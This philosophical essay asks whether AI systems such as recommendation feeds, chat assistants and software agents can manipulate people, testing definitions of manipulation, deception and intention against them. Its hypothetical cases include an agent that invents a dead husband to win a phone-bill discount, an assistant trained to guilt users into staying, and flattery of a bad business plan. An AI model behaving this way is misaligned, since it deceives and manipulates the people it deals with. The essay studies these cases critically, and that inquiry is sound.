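The hardest case has a human target. Suppose people have dimples because dimples charmed their ancestors' neighbours. A man smiles at a bank clerk out of habit, and his dimples charm her into waiving a fee she should have charged. Dimples then exist partly because they influence people like her, and their influence bypasses her reasoning. The case meets both requirements, but the man hasn't manipulated her.

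One repair is to require that the explanation lie in what X itself has learned or chosen, not in what happened to its ancestors. This excludes the dimples, the orchid and the newborn, and keeps Joan, the conditioned toddler and the feed. But a company can copy a trained program onto a new server, and the copy inherits its habits much as the man inherits his dimples. It would be odd if the original manipulated people and the copy didn't. So anyone who adopts this repair has to explain why training is part of the copy's own history if evolution isn't part of the man's.

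Graff's objection is more practical. He agrees that the condition gives the right answer about Brandon and about a social media feed that has learned to show Alice party photos before an advertisement for concert tickets. But he points out that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network, the kind of program that runs such feeds, produced a particular output. He argues that we shouldn't excuse the company just because nobody can explain how its program works. He would rather ask whether the company predictably put its users' autonomy at risk.

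The objection is weaker against feeds than it looks. Perhaps nobody can explain why the program showed Alice this photo at 9.40 pm, but we can often explain why it shows such photos to people like her, because we know what the training rewarded. Engineers could also train a copy to maximise something else and see whether the pattern disappears. And an explanation can be true even if nobody can give it.

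Chat assistants are a better example for Graff. An assistant might tell a departing user how lonely it will be without her. It may have learned this from novels, where people often part that way, in which case the line's effect on users doesn't explain why the assistant produces it. Or it may have learned this because later training rewarded longer conversations and lines like this one prolonged them. The assistant clearly meets the explanatory condition only in the second case. Because the words are the same in both cases, the user can't tell which one she is in without access to the training records.

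### The politician with good arguments

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not chosen to show the target reasons, which he calls the indifference view. A manipulator uses whatever method will change what someone thinks or does, whereas a persuader chooses a method because it will help the person see reasons for the change.

A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters are worried about it, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk draws on work by Moti Gorin to count her as a manipulator. Neither Noggle's account nor Barnhill's seems to allow this, because voters who accept a good argument for a true conclusion don't fall short of any ideal. Klenk's test is whether she would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed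 reasons to voters. A persuader would have, but the politician would have kept using the same method as long as it won votes.

Klenk may not be right about the politician. A defence barrister may give the jury good arguments only because they win acquittals, but jurors who free an innocent man for the right reasons have little to complain about. The politician's voters do have a complaint, but it may be that she let them believe she shared their concern, which would be ordinary deception. If she admitted that she didn't care and relied only on her arguments, it would be much less natural to call her manipulative.

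The same work also requires the chosen method to actually reveal reasons, and it counts an influencer who fails either requirement as manipulative. This definition is too broad. A teacher who cares about her pupils' understanding but gives them a proof with a mistake in it reveals no good reason to believe the theorem. She fails the second requirement, but she hasn't manipulated anyone. Klenk's later wording avoids this result because it concerns only why the influencer chose the method.

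Klenk has also changed his view of what mental states a manipulator needs. *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* requires that the manipulator intend the target to behave in a particular way, in order to exclude accidents, but still concludes that newsfeed algorithms manipulate. That conclusion requires treating the algorithms as agents with intentions, which contradicts the second premise. In his 2021 definition, the manipulator must likewise "aim" at something and "disregard" whether the method reveals reasons.

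*Rethinking Manipulation* defines manipulation using functions instead of intentions. Klenk gives the example of a website that makes a subscription very hard to cancel. The design's function is to keep subscribers, which explains why it is there, even if no designer or company set out to trap anyone. The function of YouTube's "watch next" program is to keep people watching. When it recommends an extremist video, the selection doesn't depend on whether the video gives the viewer any reason to watch.

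This functional requirement is close to the explanatory condition, and Klenk refers readers to Pepp and her co-authors. He adds a way to tell the teacher from the feed. The teacher chooses her explanation because it helps pupils see why something is true, while the program doesn't choose its videos for any such reason. Klenk means his two requirements as a full definition, so any influence that meets both is manipulation.

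### Does every chatbot manipulate?

The indifference view covers many cases. Klenk counts a mother as manipulative when she promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed, and he allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation. In his 2021 article he concedes that many ordinary sales count too, because the seller doesn't aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. That answers the moral objection, but it doesn't show that "manipulation" is the right word for these cases. The mother has told her son exactly what he will get and what he must do for it, which is usually called a bargain or a bribe. If bargains count as manipulation, we learn little from hearing that a feed is manipulative.

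Language models make the worry more pressing. Neither their initial training on text nor their later training, which often rewards replies that people rate highly, directly rewards showing anyone a reason. So when an assistant correctly explains a tax form and the user follows the explanation, the assistant may count as manipulating her. Klenk calls it a key challenge to avoid classing too many generative systems as manipulative. But he also has a reason to want a broad definition. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), he warns that manipulation that nobody intends may turn out to be a greater threat than people using generative AI to manipulate on purpose.

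In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating us. Most of them, he wrote, could not comprehend causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons. Whether or not that is true of today's language models, it matters much less if we define manipulation by function instead of intention. A program's explanations can have the function of revealing reasons even if the program doesn't understand reasons. Suppose developers reward an assistant only when users can afterwards say in their own words why the answer is right, and can spot a mistake planted in a similar answer. The assistant would then produce its explanations partly because explanations like them had helped people see reasons.

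An assistant that learned from approval alone would be a mixed case, because people like both good explanations and flattery. Klenk proposes comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. By that test, the assistant manipulates when it flatters a user about a bad business plan and probably doesn't when it explains a tax form well, though it is unclear how closely the two methods have to match. The indifference view then counts fewer systems as manipulative than it seemed to, but only if we judge each reply separately and know a good deal about how developers trained the system.

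### Othello and the cyborg

On Klenk's separate account of being manipulated, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. He illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe she is unfaithful. Iago wrongs Othello, and this wrong explains both the belief and the killing. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, his behaviour would have been just as terrible, but nobody would have manipulated him into it.

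A belief produced by manipulation can be true. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. Klenk argues that it also doesn't matter what Iago is. If he turned out to be a cyborg, the same thing would be wrong with Othello's beliefs. Klenk also draws on David Enoch's similar account of what is wrong with some preferences formed under deep oppression. When an injustice explains why someone wants so little for herself, something is wrong with her preference even if she is content with it.

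People often manipulate each other in harmless ways, as in flirting, which may seem to involve no injustice. Klenk answers that an injustice can be trivial, so being flirted with may involve one that hardly matters. A different problem is that injustices explain many things unrelated to manipulation. If a thief steals a woman's car, the theft explains why she walks to work, but he hasn't manipulated her into walking. Klenk's phrase "in the right way" has to exclude such cases, and most of the difficulty lies in explaining how.

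The account is also harder to apply to machines than the cyborg example suggests. In Othello's case, the injustice is Iago's manipulative treatment of him. We can't say that the injustice in the propaganda feed case was manipulation, because we are trying to find out whether anyone manipulated the viewers. We need some other wrong, such as a violation of a right to form political beliefs without this kind of interference. Klenk thinks that work on epistemic injustice, which concerns wrongs done to people as knowers, can supply such wrongs. If it does, the man who came to believe that an election was stolen was manipulated, even if the feed did not manipulate him.

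### What people would endorse

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also focuses on the people a system influences, because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He compares what people believe and do after reading its output with what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. A person in these conditions is given all the relevant public information and enough time to think about it, but is not assumed to reason well.

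A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a listener's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a used car will need a new gearbox within a year, and would put it at 60 per cent if she had all the information. A statement that lowers her estimate to 30 per cent is deceptive, and so is one that frightens her into raising it to 90 per cent, because either would leave her 30 points away from 60 instead of 20.

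Manipulation concerns choices rather than beliefs. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the listener choose something that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would regard as worse for her actual situation than what she would otherwise have chosen. The statement needn't be false or covert. For example, a carmaker could manipulate buyers by mentioning that its car won a safety award and leaving out that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

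The standard depends on the person's own judgement because Tarsney doesn't want AI systems to be paternalistic. If the standard were true belief, a system might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people went on believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. A drawback of his definition is that a chatbot doesn't deceive a man when it confirms a conspiracy theory he would still believe after reading everything.

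Under Tarsney's definition, manipulation can be accidental. If we applied it to people, someone who sincerely recommended a restaurant that had recently gotten worse would be manipulating her friend. Tarsney, however, is proposing a stricter standard for AI than we apply to each other. A regulator who wants fewer misleading statements may not care how they come about. But a standard designed for that purpose is poor evidence about what "manipulation" ordinarily means, so it does little to refute the first premise.

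Tarsney's definition can also be too lenient. Suppose an assistant invents a story about a dying patient to frighten a smoker into quitting, and the smoker would endorse quitting if she had all the facts. By this definition, the story deceives her about the patient but doesn't manipulate her choice, though most people would say it does. Tarsney looks at outcomes rather than at how the influence works because bypassing deliberation can be harmless, as when someone follows a trustworthy adviser without thinking. The smoker's case suggests that how the influence works matters too.

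### Deception in animals

Biologists have had to define deception for organisms that may not have mental states. Kenton and colleagues (2021) adapted one such definition, by Searcy and Nowicki, to AI, and Tarsney discusses the result. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that something was the case, but it isn't the case. The orchid meets this definition. The male wasp registers the scent and tries to mate, which benefits the orchid and would be appropriate if there were a female, but there is none.

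The software agent that tells a phone company's clerk that the customer is recently widowed also fits the definition, as long as something counts as a benefit to the agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest identifying that benefit from the objective the agent was trained on, or from the goals we can infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney thinks the first approach is too narrow and the second brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to machines. The same question arises for *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that also takes its definition from the theory of animal signals, because it describes deceptive systems as securing outcomes that benefit themselves.

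Accidents are a problem here too. Suppose a bird's sneeze happens to sound like an alarm call, and its rivals fly off and leave it the food. The bird benefits, and flying off would have been appropriate if there had been a hawk. The case meets every part of the definition, even though the bird only sneezed. Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte (2018) propose instead that a deceptive state is one that has the function of causing misinformation, whether or not it benefits the deceiver or harms the target. If functions depend on past effects, the sneeze has no such function, but a false alarm does if the bird gives it because earlier false alarms drove rivals away from food. This solution, reached from the study of animals, is much the same as the explanatory condition, and it also avoids having to say what benefits a program.

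It is less clear how much this proves about manipulation. A defender of the first premise can accept the biologists' definition as a useful technical one and still deny that an orchid deceives anybody in the everyday sense. Language Log's *AI deception?* makes a related complaint about reports that language models deceive people "on purpose". It objects that researchers attribute communicative intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing the philosophical problems, which scientists had already met in work on the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Researchers can use a functional definition to study misleading signals without claiming that they are sent on purpose, but they can't use it to settle whether manipulation in the everyday sense requires intention.

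### Four cases compared

The table compares the definitions of manipulation on four kinds of case. For Joan, it uses the version in which she gives lavish presents where they will cause guilt. It also extends Tarsney's definition to cover influences other than statements.

| Definition | Accidents (Jane, Daniel's stranger) | Joan's presents | The politician with good arguments | The propaganda feed |
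|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnhill, Wood | Yes, as worded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pepp and co-authors | No | Possibly: meets both requirements | No: does not bypass reasoning | Possibly: meets both requirements, and they conclude that it does |
| Klenk, indifference view | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klenk, being manipulated | No | Yes, if she wrongs her relatives | Yes, if her indifference wrongs the voters | Yes, if an injustice explains the viewing |
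| Tarsney | Yes | Only if her relatives would reject what they did | No, if voters would endorse their choice | Yes, for viewers who would reject what they did |

The definitions disagree most about accidents and the politician, and much less about Joan and the feed. None of them makes having a mind a reason to count Joan, but not the feed, as a manipulator. Someone who thinks that Joan manipulates her relatives but the feed does not manipulate its viewers must point to a difference these definitions leave out. The obvious candidate is that Joan intends, without knowing it, for her relatives to feel guilty.

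## Whether a machine can have intentions

Joan gives lavish presents when they will cause guilt, much as the feed shows videos when they will keep people watching. To say that Joan intends something and the feed doesn't, we need to know what an intention is. Four theories have shaped much of the discussion, and a machine could meet the requirements of some far more easily than others.

### Four theories of intention

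Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) holds that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why are you doing that?" applies, when it asks for the person's reason and not just a cause. If a neighbour overheard Margaret telling Tom how quiet the house is and asked her why, she could answer "So that he'll come home." If the neighbour asked why she was shouting and she said she hadn't realised she was, then she wasn't shouting intentionally. Anscombe also holds that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe themselves. Joan has no such knowledge of the guilt she causes, so on this theory it is hard to say that she causes it intentionally. But Anscombe allows that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although the cat can't tell anyone its reason.

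In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for acting consists of a desire and a belief that the action will help satisfy it, and that the two must cause the action. Margaret wants Tom home and believes that talk of an empty house will bring him. If she mentioned the house purely out of habit, that desire and belief were not her reason. They must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Davidson despaired of saying exactly what the right way is.

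Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. Someone can want both to eat a chocolate cake and to lose weight, but once she intends to eat the cake, she has settled the matter. Cohen and Levesque, who developed Bratman's ideas for computer science, defined intention as "choice with commitment", and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) borrows their definition. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) explains that intentions also store the results of deliberation. A woman who decides in the morning to go to the bakery later needn't decide again at noon, even if she hasn't yet chosen what to buy besides rye bread.

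On Bratman's theory, an intention also affects what a person does before she carries it out. Suppose Margaret decides in October that Tom will come home for Christmas. She now has to work out how to get him there. She turns down her sister's invitation to Spain, because she can't go and also have Tom home. If her first phone call fails, she makes another. She may foresee that the calls will upset Tom's girlfriend, but because that isn't her aim, she doesn't look for ways to upset her.

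Daniel Dennett's theory is the least demanding. We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. In a 1981 line that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he writes that anything whose behaviour this method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He describes a programmer who remarked that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This was not written anywhere in the program, but the remark was useful to anyone about to play against it.

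### The feed, the assistant and the agent

The theories give different results for the three kinds of machine.

| What the theory demands | Feed-ranking algorithm | Chat assistant | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe: acting for reasons one can normally give | Unmet | Disputed: it gives reasons, but they may be guesses | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Davidson: a desire and a belief cause the act in the right way | Disputed: it has estimates, but perhaps nothing like a desire | Disputed | Disputed, but more plausible if a written plan guides the act |
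| Bratman: a stable plan that constrains later reasoning | Mostly unmet | Partly met within a conversation | Largely met during a task |
| Dennett: beliefs and desires predict the behaviour well | Met, though a simpler description may do as well | Mostly met | Met |

The feed is the weakest candidate for having intentions. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook gives a video recommender rough ratings on eight dimensions of agency. The recommender scores high on goal-directedness, because training shaped the whole system to increase viewing time. It scores much lower on coordinating earlier actions with later ones. Such a program can compare sequences of recommendations by predicting how the user will respond, which is a little like planning. But it does nothing until a user prompts it, and it has no memory in which to keep a project going. It also can't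 reflect on its goals or explain them.

Whether a feed has anything like a desire may depend on how engineers trained it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes supervised learning from reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a program might guess whether a user will click on a video, and training corrects each guess against what the user did. In reinforcement learning, the program receives a numerical reward for the results of its choices, including results that may come much later. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only this method is sensitive to what an output is useful for. A supervised feed might show a man a conspiracy video because he is likely to click on it. A feed trained by reinforcement might show him the same video because men who watch it come back every evening for a month. The second feed is much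 closer to steering him.

A feed easily meets Dennett's demand, since we can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants us to keep watching. But we could predict a simple feed equally well by supposing that it puts the video with the highest estimate at the top, so talk of wanting adds little. At most, the feed aims to keep people watching, not to make anyone believe that an election was stolen. That aim would be enough for Baron, who requires only that a manipulator try to get the target to do something, but it would not satisfy Noggle's 1996 account.

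A chat assistant can at least answer Anscombe's question. If it tells a user that it would be lonely without her and she asks why it said that, it will give a reason, perhaps that it had enjoyed the conversation. But it might give an equally fluent reason for a line that someone else had inserted into the transcript, so its answer may be a guess about the text rather than knowledge of what it was doing. This shows that we can't rely on the assistant's account of its reason, but not that it had none, since people also invent reasons for things they did from other causes.

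Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people ask each other questions because they want to know something and believe the hearer may know the answer. For the assistant to have this sort of reason for its line about loneliness, the line must be produced jointly by a state that works like a wish that the user stay and another that works like a belief that the line will keep her. If the assistant produces the line only because characters in novels often say such things when they part, neither state is involved.

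The software agent comes closest to fitting Bratman's account of intention. When two polite requests to the phone company fail, the agent keeps the goal of a lower bill and looks for another means. We can also use Bratman's theory to ask whether the agent intends the clerk to believe that the customer's husband has died. If the clerk mentions a discount for the bereaved and asks when he died, an agent that intends her to believe the story will invent a date and avoid later referring to him as alive. But if the agent merely wrote a sentence typical of hard-luck letters, it may contradict the story by answering that the customer is married.

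### The Chinese room and the thirsty lawn

Some philosophers would deny that the agent intends anything, whatever it writes next. The best-known argument for this is John Searle's (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones listed in the rules, and passes back answers so good that everyone takes him for a native speaker, though he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program does no more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. In his view, the symbols have meaning only for the people who write and read them. If he is right, the word "widowed" means nothing to the agent, and it can't intend the clerk to believe that the customer is a widow.

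A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, work outdoors, and still understand nothing. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) discusses a later passage in which Searle compares a thirsty man, a thirsty lawn and a French sentence that means "I am very thirsty". The thirsty man really has a state that is about drinking, while the lawn only behaves as if it had one. The sentence is about thirst, but it gets its meaning from the people who use it. Critics of machine thought often put language models in the same class as the sentence.

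Cappelen and Dever reply that many human thoughts also derive their meaning from elsewhere. Alex, for example, can think that quarks come in three colours because she learned some words from physicists, and those words already had their meaning. If borrowed meaning doesn't stop her from believing something about quarks, it shouldn't stop a language model. This is a good answer if the only objection is that the meaning is borrowed. But Searle can say that Alex understands her borrowed words at least a little, while he understands none of the symbols in his room. Answering him would require an account of understanding, which the example of Alex doesn't provide.

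If Searle's argument works, the agent has no intention at all, not even an unconscious one like Joan's. But the argument doesn't establish that machines could never have intentions. Searle thought that the brain is a machine, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He claimed that no machine thinks merely by running a program.

More recently, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reached a similar conclusion about language models without relying on the room. In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, they argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if it had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues instead that chatbots produce meaningful language even if they lack the desires and communicative intentions behind ordinary speech. This seems right in the clerk's case.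 She knows what "recently widowed" means and can form a false belief by reading it, whether or not the agent meant anything by it. So the agent could mislead her without intending to, but that isn't enough for manipulation if the first premise is true.

### Consciousness and something to lose

A simpler argument is that machines can't intend anything because they aren't conscious. As it stands, this doesn't help defenders of the first premise who allow unconscious intentions. In Searle's subtler version, a mental state can be unconscious only if its owner could, at least in principle, become conscious of it. Joan could become conscious of what she is doing, for instance if her sister pointed out the pattern. If a feed has no consciousness, it could never become conscious of its aim, so on Searle's view that aim isn't an unconscious intention.

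But it is unclear why manipulation should require this kind of intention. Suppose a man has spent years turning his colleagues against each other by carefully choosing what to confide in each of them. We then learn that he has never had any experiences, though his brain otherwise works as we had assumed. We might stop resenting him and wonder whether he could deserve blame. But it would be odd to conclude that he had never manipulated anybody, because his colleagues' complaint was about how he chose what to tell them, and we have learned nothing new about that.

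Someone who shares Dennett's approach won't accept the restriction. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism, the view that a thing has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour well, doesn't require consciousness. And the appeal to consciousness supports the "never" claim only if no machine could be conscious, which is at least as hard to establish as the claim that no machine could have intentions.

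Others think a machine can't aim at anything because it has nothing to lose. A bacterium swims towards sugar because it will die without food, whereas nothing bad happens to a recommender if everyone stops using it. Crook notes that a recommender does nothing to maintain the physical conditions it needs to exist. Cappelen and Dever quote a stronger claim from Butlin and Viebahn, that nothing is good or bad for large language models.

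Cappelen and Dever answer that ChatGPT has goals, such as answering questions helpfully, and that things go worse for it if we thwart them. They respond to the objection that these goals come from its trainers by saying that children also get many of their interests from their parents, which is a fair comparison. But they infer that ChatGPT has something at stake from the claim that it has goals. The objection they are answering is that nothing can have goals unless it has something at stake, so someone who accepts it will deny that ChatGPT has these goals.

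A better answer is that people often aim at things that make no difference to them. An executor may work hard to carry out the will of an aunt he disliked. A defender of the argument can reply that the executor is a living creature, and that he could never have had aims if he hadn't first had needs. That may be true of people, but it doesn't follow that needs are the only possible source of aims. Engineers might also build a machine that has to find its own power and repair its own parts. The argument wouldn't rule out intentions in that machine, so it gives us little reason to think that machines can never have them.

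### Playing a character

Someone who thinks machines could have intentions may still deny that current language models do. One reason is that a model seems to have no settled wants. It will argue for a new tax when one user asks, and against it when another does. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chat assistant as playing a character, or as maintaining many possible characters at once.

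They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. An assistant may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we rerun its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, in which case it had never committed to one.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains how a program without settled aims could still write as though it had some. Inferring what a text's author wanted helps a model predict how the text continues. For example, a model that has read half a begging letter will continue it better if it infers that the writer wants money. Andreas argues that models represent such goals, and that these representations can influence what the models write the way an author's communicative intentions would.

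An actor who plays Iago doesn't intend to ruin anyone. But suppose the same actor phones a pensioner, pretends to be her grandson in a foreign jail, and collects two thousand pounds. He is still playing a part, but now the part guides what he does to a real person. The agent that writes to the phone company is more like the caller than the actor on stage. Shanahan and his co-authors themselves warn that someone who had lost real money would take little comfort in hearing that the program had only been role-playing.

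A defender of "not yet" can point out that the caller has an aim of his own behind the role, which is to get the money, while the agent may have none. The difference is real, but it isn't clear that manipulation depends on it. Margaret's phone call may have taken ten minutes, and her intention needn't have lasted any longer. If the aim of a lower bill guides the agent from its first message until the clerk gives in, the aim lasts as long as the influence does, even if the same program plays a different role the next day.

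Language models may also be less changeable than the comparison suggests. Daily Nous (2025) quotes a report by Anthropic, which found "consistent behavioral preferences" in its model Claude. In several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to avoid tasks that might help cause real-world harm, and favoured creative or helpful work and conversations about philosophy. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a preference for some tasks over others isn't an intention to influence anyone. Still, the finding is some evidence against the claim that language models have no stable wants.

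Critics have also pointed to models that lost track of their plans. Cappelen and Dever object that poor performance doesn't show that a capacity is absent, since children drop their plans too and we don't doubt that they have some. There is also more recent evidence. *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal article by Gervais and Nay, reports experimental evidence that software agents keep to a coherent objective through a chain of failures and invent negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. Gervais and Nay don't conclude that the agents have minds, because they think the law can treat conduct as intentional for particular purposes without settling that question. But it is no longer safe to argue that machines don't have intentions yet because they can't pursue a goal past the first obstacle.

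The more serious doubts concern commitment. The philosopher Iwan Williams, drawing heavily on Bratman, lists five marks of intention in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode. An intention directs behaviour rather than merely describing the world. It can concern the next second or next summer, and it can be as precise as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job. It commits a person to one course of action, and it shapes her further planning. Williams looked for these marks in representations that researchers have found inside language models. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, these representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways.

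Williams was studying what goes on inside a model, but a software agent usually also has a written plan, which it consults and revises. A forgetful man with a good diary can have firm intentions for next month, even if he would forget them by evening without it. If the diary counts towards his commitments, it is hard to see why the plan shouldn't count towards the agent's.

Williams suggests in the podcast that the question may have no clean yes or no answer, since a state can have some marks of an intention and lack others. This is awkward for the argument that no machine manipulates, because its second premise is an unqualified claim that machines lack the intentions they would need. A defender of the argument must say which of the five marks manipulation requires. Having plans for next summer surely isn't one of them, because a person who lives entirely in the present can still manipulate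 a friend into lending him fifty pounds.

### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever think we already have good reason to credit language models with intentions. They begin with an observation most users would accept, that ChatGPT understands and answers our question when we ask it for the capital of France. Answering is an action, and an action is strong evidence of an intention. By steps like these they conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours, with beliefs, desires and plans. They don't claim that having a mind simply consists in producing the right answers. They compare the evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He might be innocent, but that mere possibility gives us no reason to doubt that he is the murderer.

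Finding Jones with a knife beside a corpse is ordinarily evidence of murder, but finding such a figure in a waxworks is not, because the makers set out to copy how murderers look. Similarly, developers train a language model on a vast amount of text that people wrote with intentions, and reward it for continuing such text convincingly. We should therefore expect it to produce the usual signs of intention whether or not it has any. ChatGPT may still have intentions, but its sentences are much weaker evidence of them than the same sentences from a stranger would be.

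An agent's behaviour over a long task is better evidence, especially when the agent meets obstacles that its training text probably didn't cover. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model for beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile a method unless it is grounded in behaviour. The evidence about Joan was also a pattern of behaviour. We could look for a similar pattern in the phone-bill agent by checking whether it tells hard-luck stories only to clerks who can grant discounts, and whether it stops once the bill comes down.

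Interpretationists hold that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that they make sense of, so a pattern of such behavior is more than evidence of them. *AI Wellbeing* applies this view to characters that Park and colleagues (2023) built with a language model. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the characters considered their goals when deciding what to pay attention to. If we can best make sense of what this character does by supposing that she wants to hold the party, then on this view she wants to hold it.

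Interpretationists need more than a good prediction in a single case, because the same beliefs and desires should explain a system's choices across many situations. This requirement is a reply to critics who will say that interpretationism attributes desires too easily. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the standard in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act.

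Butlin's case for agency doesn't depend on language. If he is right, a video recommender trained with reinforcement learning is an agent, even though it can't describe its goals. An agent need not intend to deceive or mislead, since a chess program can pursue checkmate without aiming to make its opponent believe anything. But for Baron's purposes, it would be enough if the recommender aimed to keep a man in front of the screen, or the agent aimed to get the clerk to lower the bill.

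There is a similar dispute in the philosophy of art. Many philosophers argue that AI models aren't artists because making art requires intentions and the models have none. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, Williams and five co-authors distinguish three kinds of intention that artists might need, and cite evidence that all three may arise in at least some models. They conclude that if AI models can't be artists, the reason is probably not a lack of intentions.

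### Can a machine care too little?

There might be another reason to doubt that machines can manipulate. For Baron, a manipulator must have an aim and also take too little care over how she pursues it. A machine may well have no concern for anybody, but that counts as too little only if some concern was due. Nobody thinks a landslide owes any concern to the village below it, and it is doubtful that a feed or a software agent owes anyone anything.

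If this is right, the argument that machines don't manipulate could still hold even if machines have intentions. A defender could say that manipulation requires insufficient concern, that only someone who owes concern can show too little of it, and that machines owe none. This version has an advantage over the original, because a machine's greater skill at pursuing goals wouldn't be enough to refute it.

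One might reply that people who can't feel concern still manipulate others. Psychologists commonly list manipulativeness among the signs of psychopathy. Some philosophers think that a psychopath who can't grasp why other people matter deserves little or no blame, but we still call him manipulative. The defender can answer that the psychopath, like any adult, owes people concern but can't provide it. Toddlers are harder for the defender to explain. A two-year-old who cries to get a biscuit owes his father little consideration, yet parents readily call such crying manipulative. Either they are speaking loosely, or manipulation doesn't depend on what the manipulator owes.

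We could instead judge the machine by the standard for the job it is doing. A human negotiator who invented a dead husband to get a discount would show too little concern for the clerk. We can hold the agent's choices to the same standard without supposing that the agent has duties, much as we can say that a lift door closes too hard without supposing that it has a duty to be gentle. We would look at how the agent chooses its methods, asking whether it treats the falsity of the story as a reason against using it, and whether it would drop the story if the clerk might lose her job over the discount. If neither makes any difference, the agent chooses its methods much as a person who didn't care would. An agent that checked the facts with the customer first, and accepted a smaller discount when the truth wouldn't get a bigger one, would meet the standard even if it felt nothing for the clerk.

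Baron might object that a lift door, unlike a manipulative person, is never impatient with anyone's reasoning. But that impatience is part of her account of manipulativeness as a vice. Someone could agree that software has no vices and still say that the agent manipulated the clerk, because it aimed to get a discount from her and chose its methods without giving any weight to whether she had a good reason to grant one.

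## Formal tests for intent in artificial agents

Some computer scientists define intent by how a system's choices depend on outcomes, and make no claim about consciousness or human-like thought. The phone-bill agent has this functional intent if it tells the clerk about a dead husband to get a discount and would drop the story if the discount were already certain.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, study systems that manipulate people although no designer wanted them to. They compare definitions of such manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm is hard to measure because we have to know how she would have fared otherwise. Her earlier self is not an adequate baseline, since people change anyway and some changes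 are good for them, as when a news feed keeps someone informed.

A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward in training. Training that rewards viewing time gives a video recommender an incentive to draw users into a long series, because people who have already watched six episodes are reluctant to stop. But the recommender may never learn to do this, perhaps because it had too little data or because training produced another strategy. A program with random settings might, very rarely, draw someone into a long series by chance.

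Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish systematic behaviour from flukes. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status, and admit that there is no agreement on what it takes to understand a system this way. As in Dennett's theory, a lot depends on whether the description is apt, so the definition needs a test for when it is.

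### If the outcome were certain anyway

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes a formal test for intent. An agent acts in order to bring about an outcome if some other act would serve the agent at least as well were the outcome certain anyway. Someone who lights a fire to burn down a neighbour's house meets this test, because she could have stayed indoors if the house had been going to burn regardless. Someone who lights a fire to get rid of brush does not, because he would still have needed the fire.

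This test differs from the explanatory condition, which concerns how a system came to behave as it does. The toddler whose crying has become a reflex meets that condition, but he would cry even with a biscuit in his hand, so he doesn't cry to get one.

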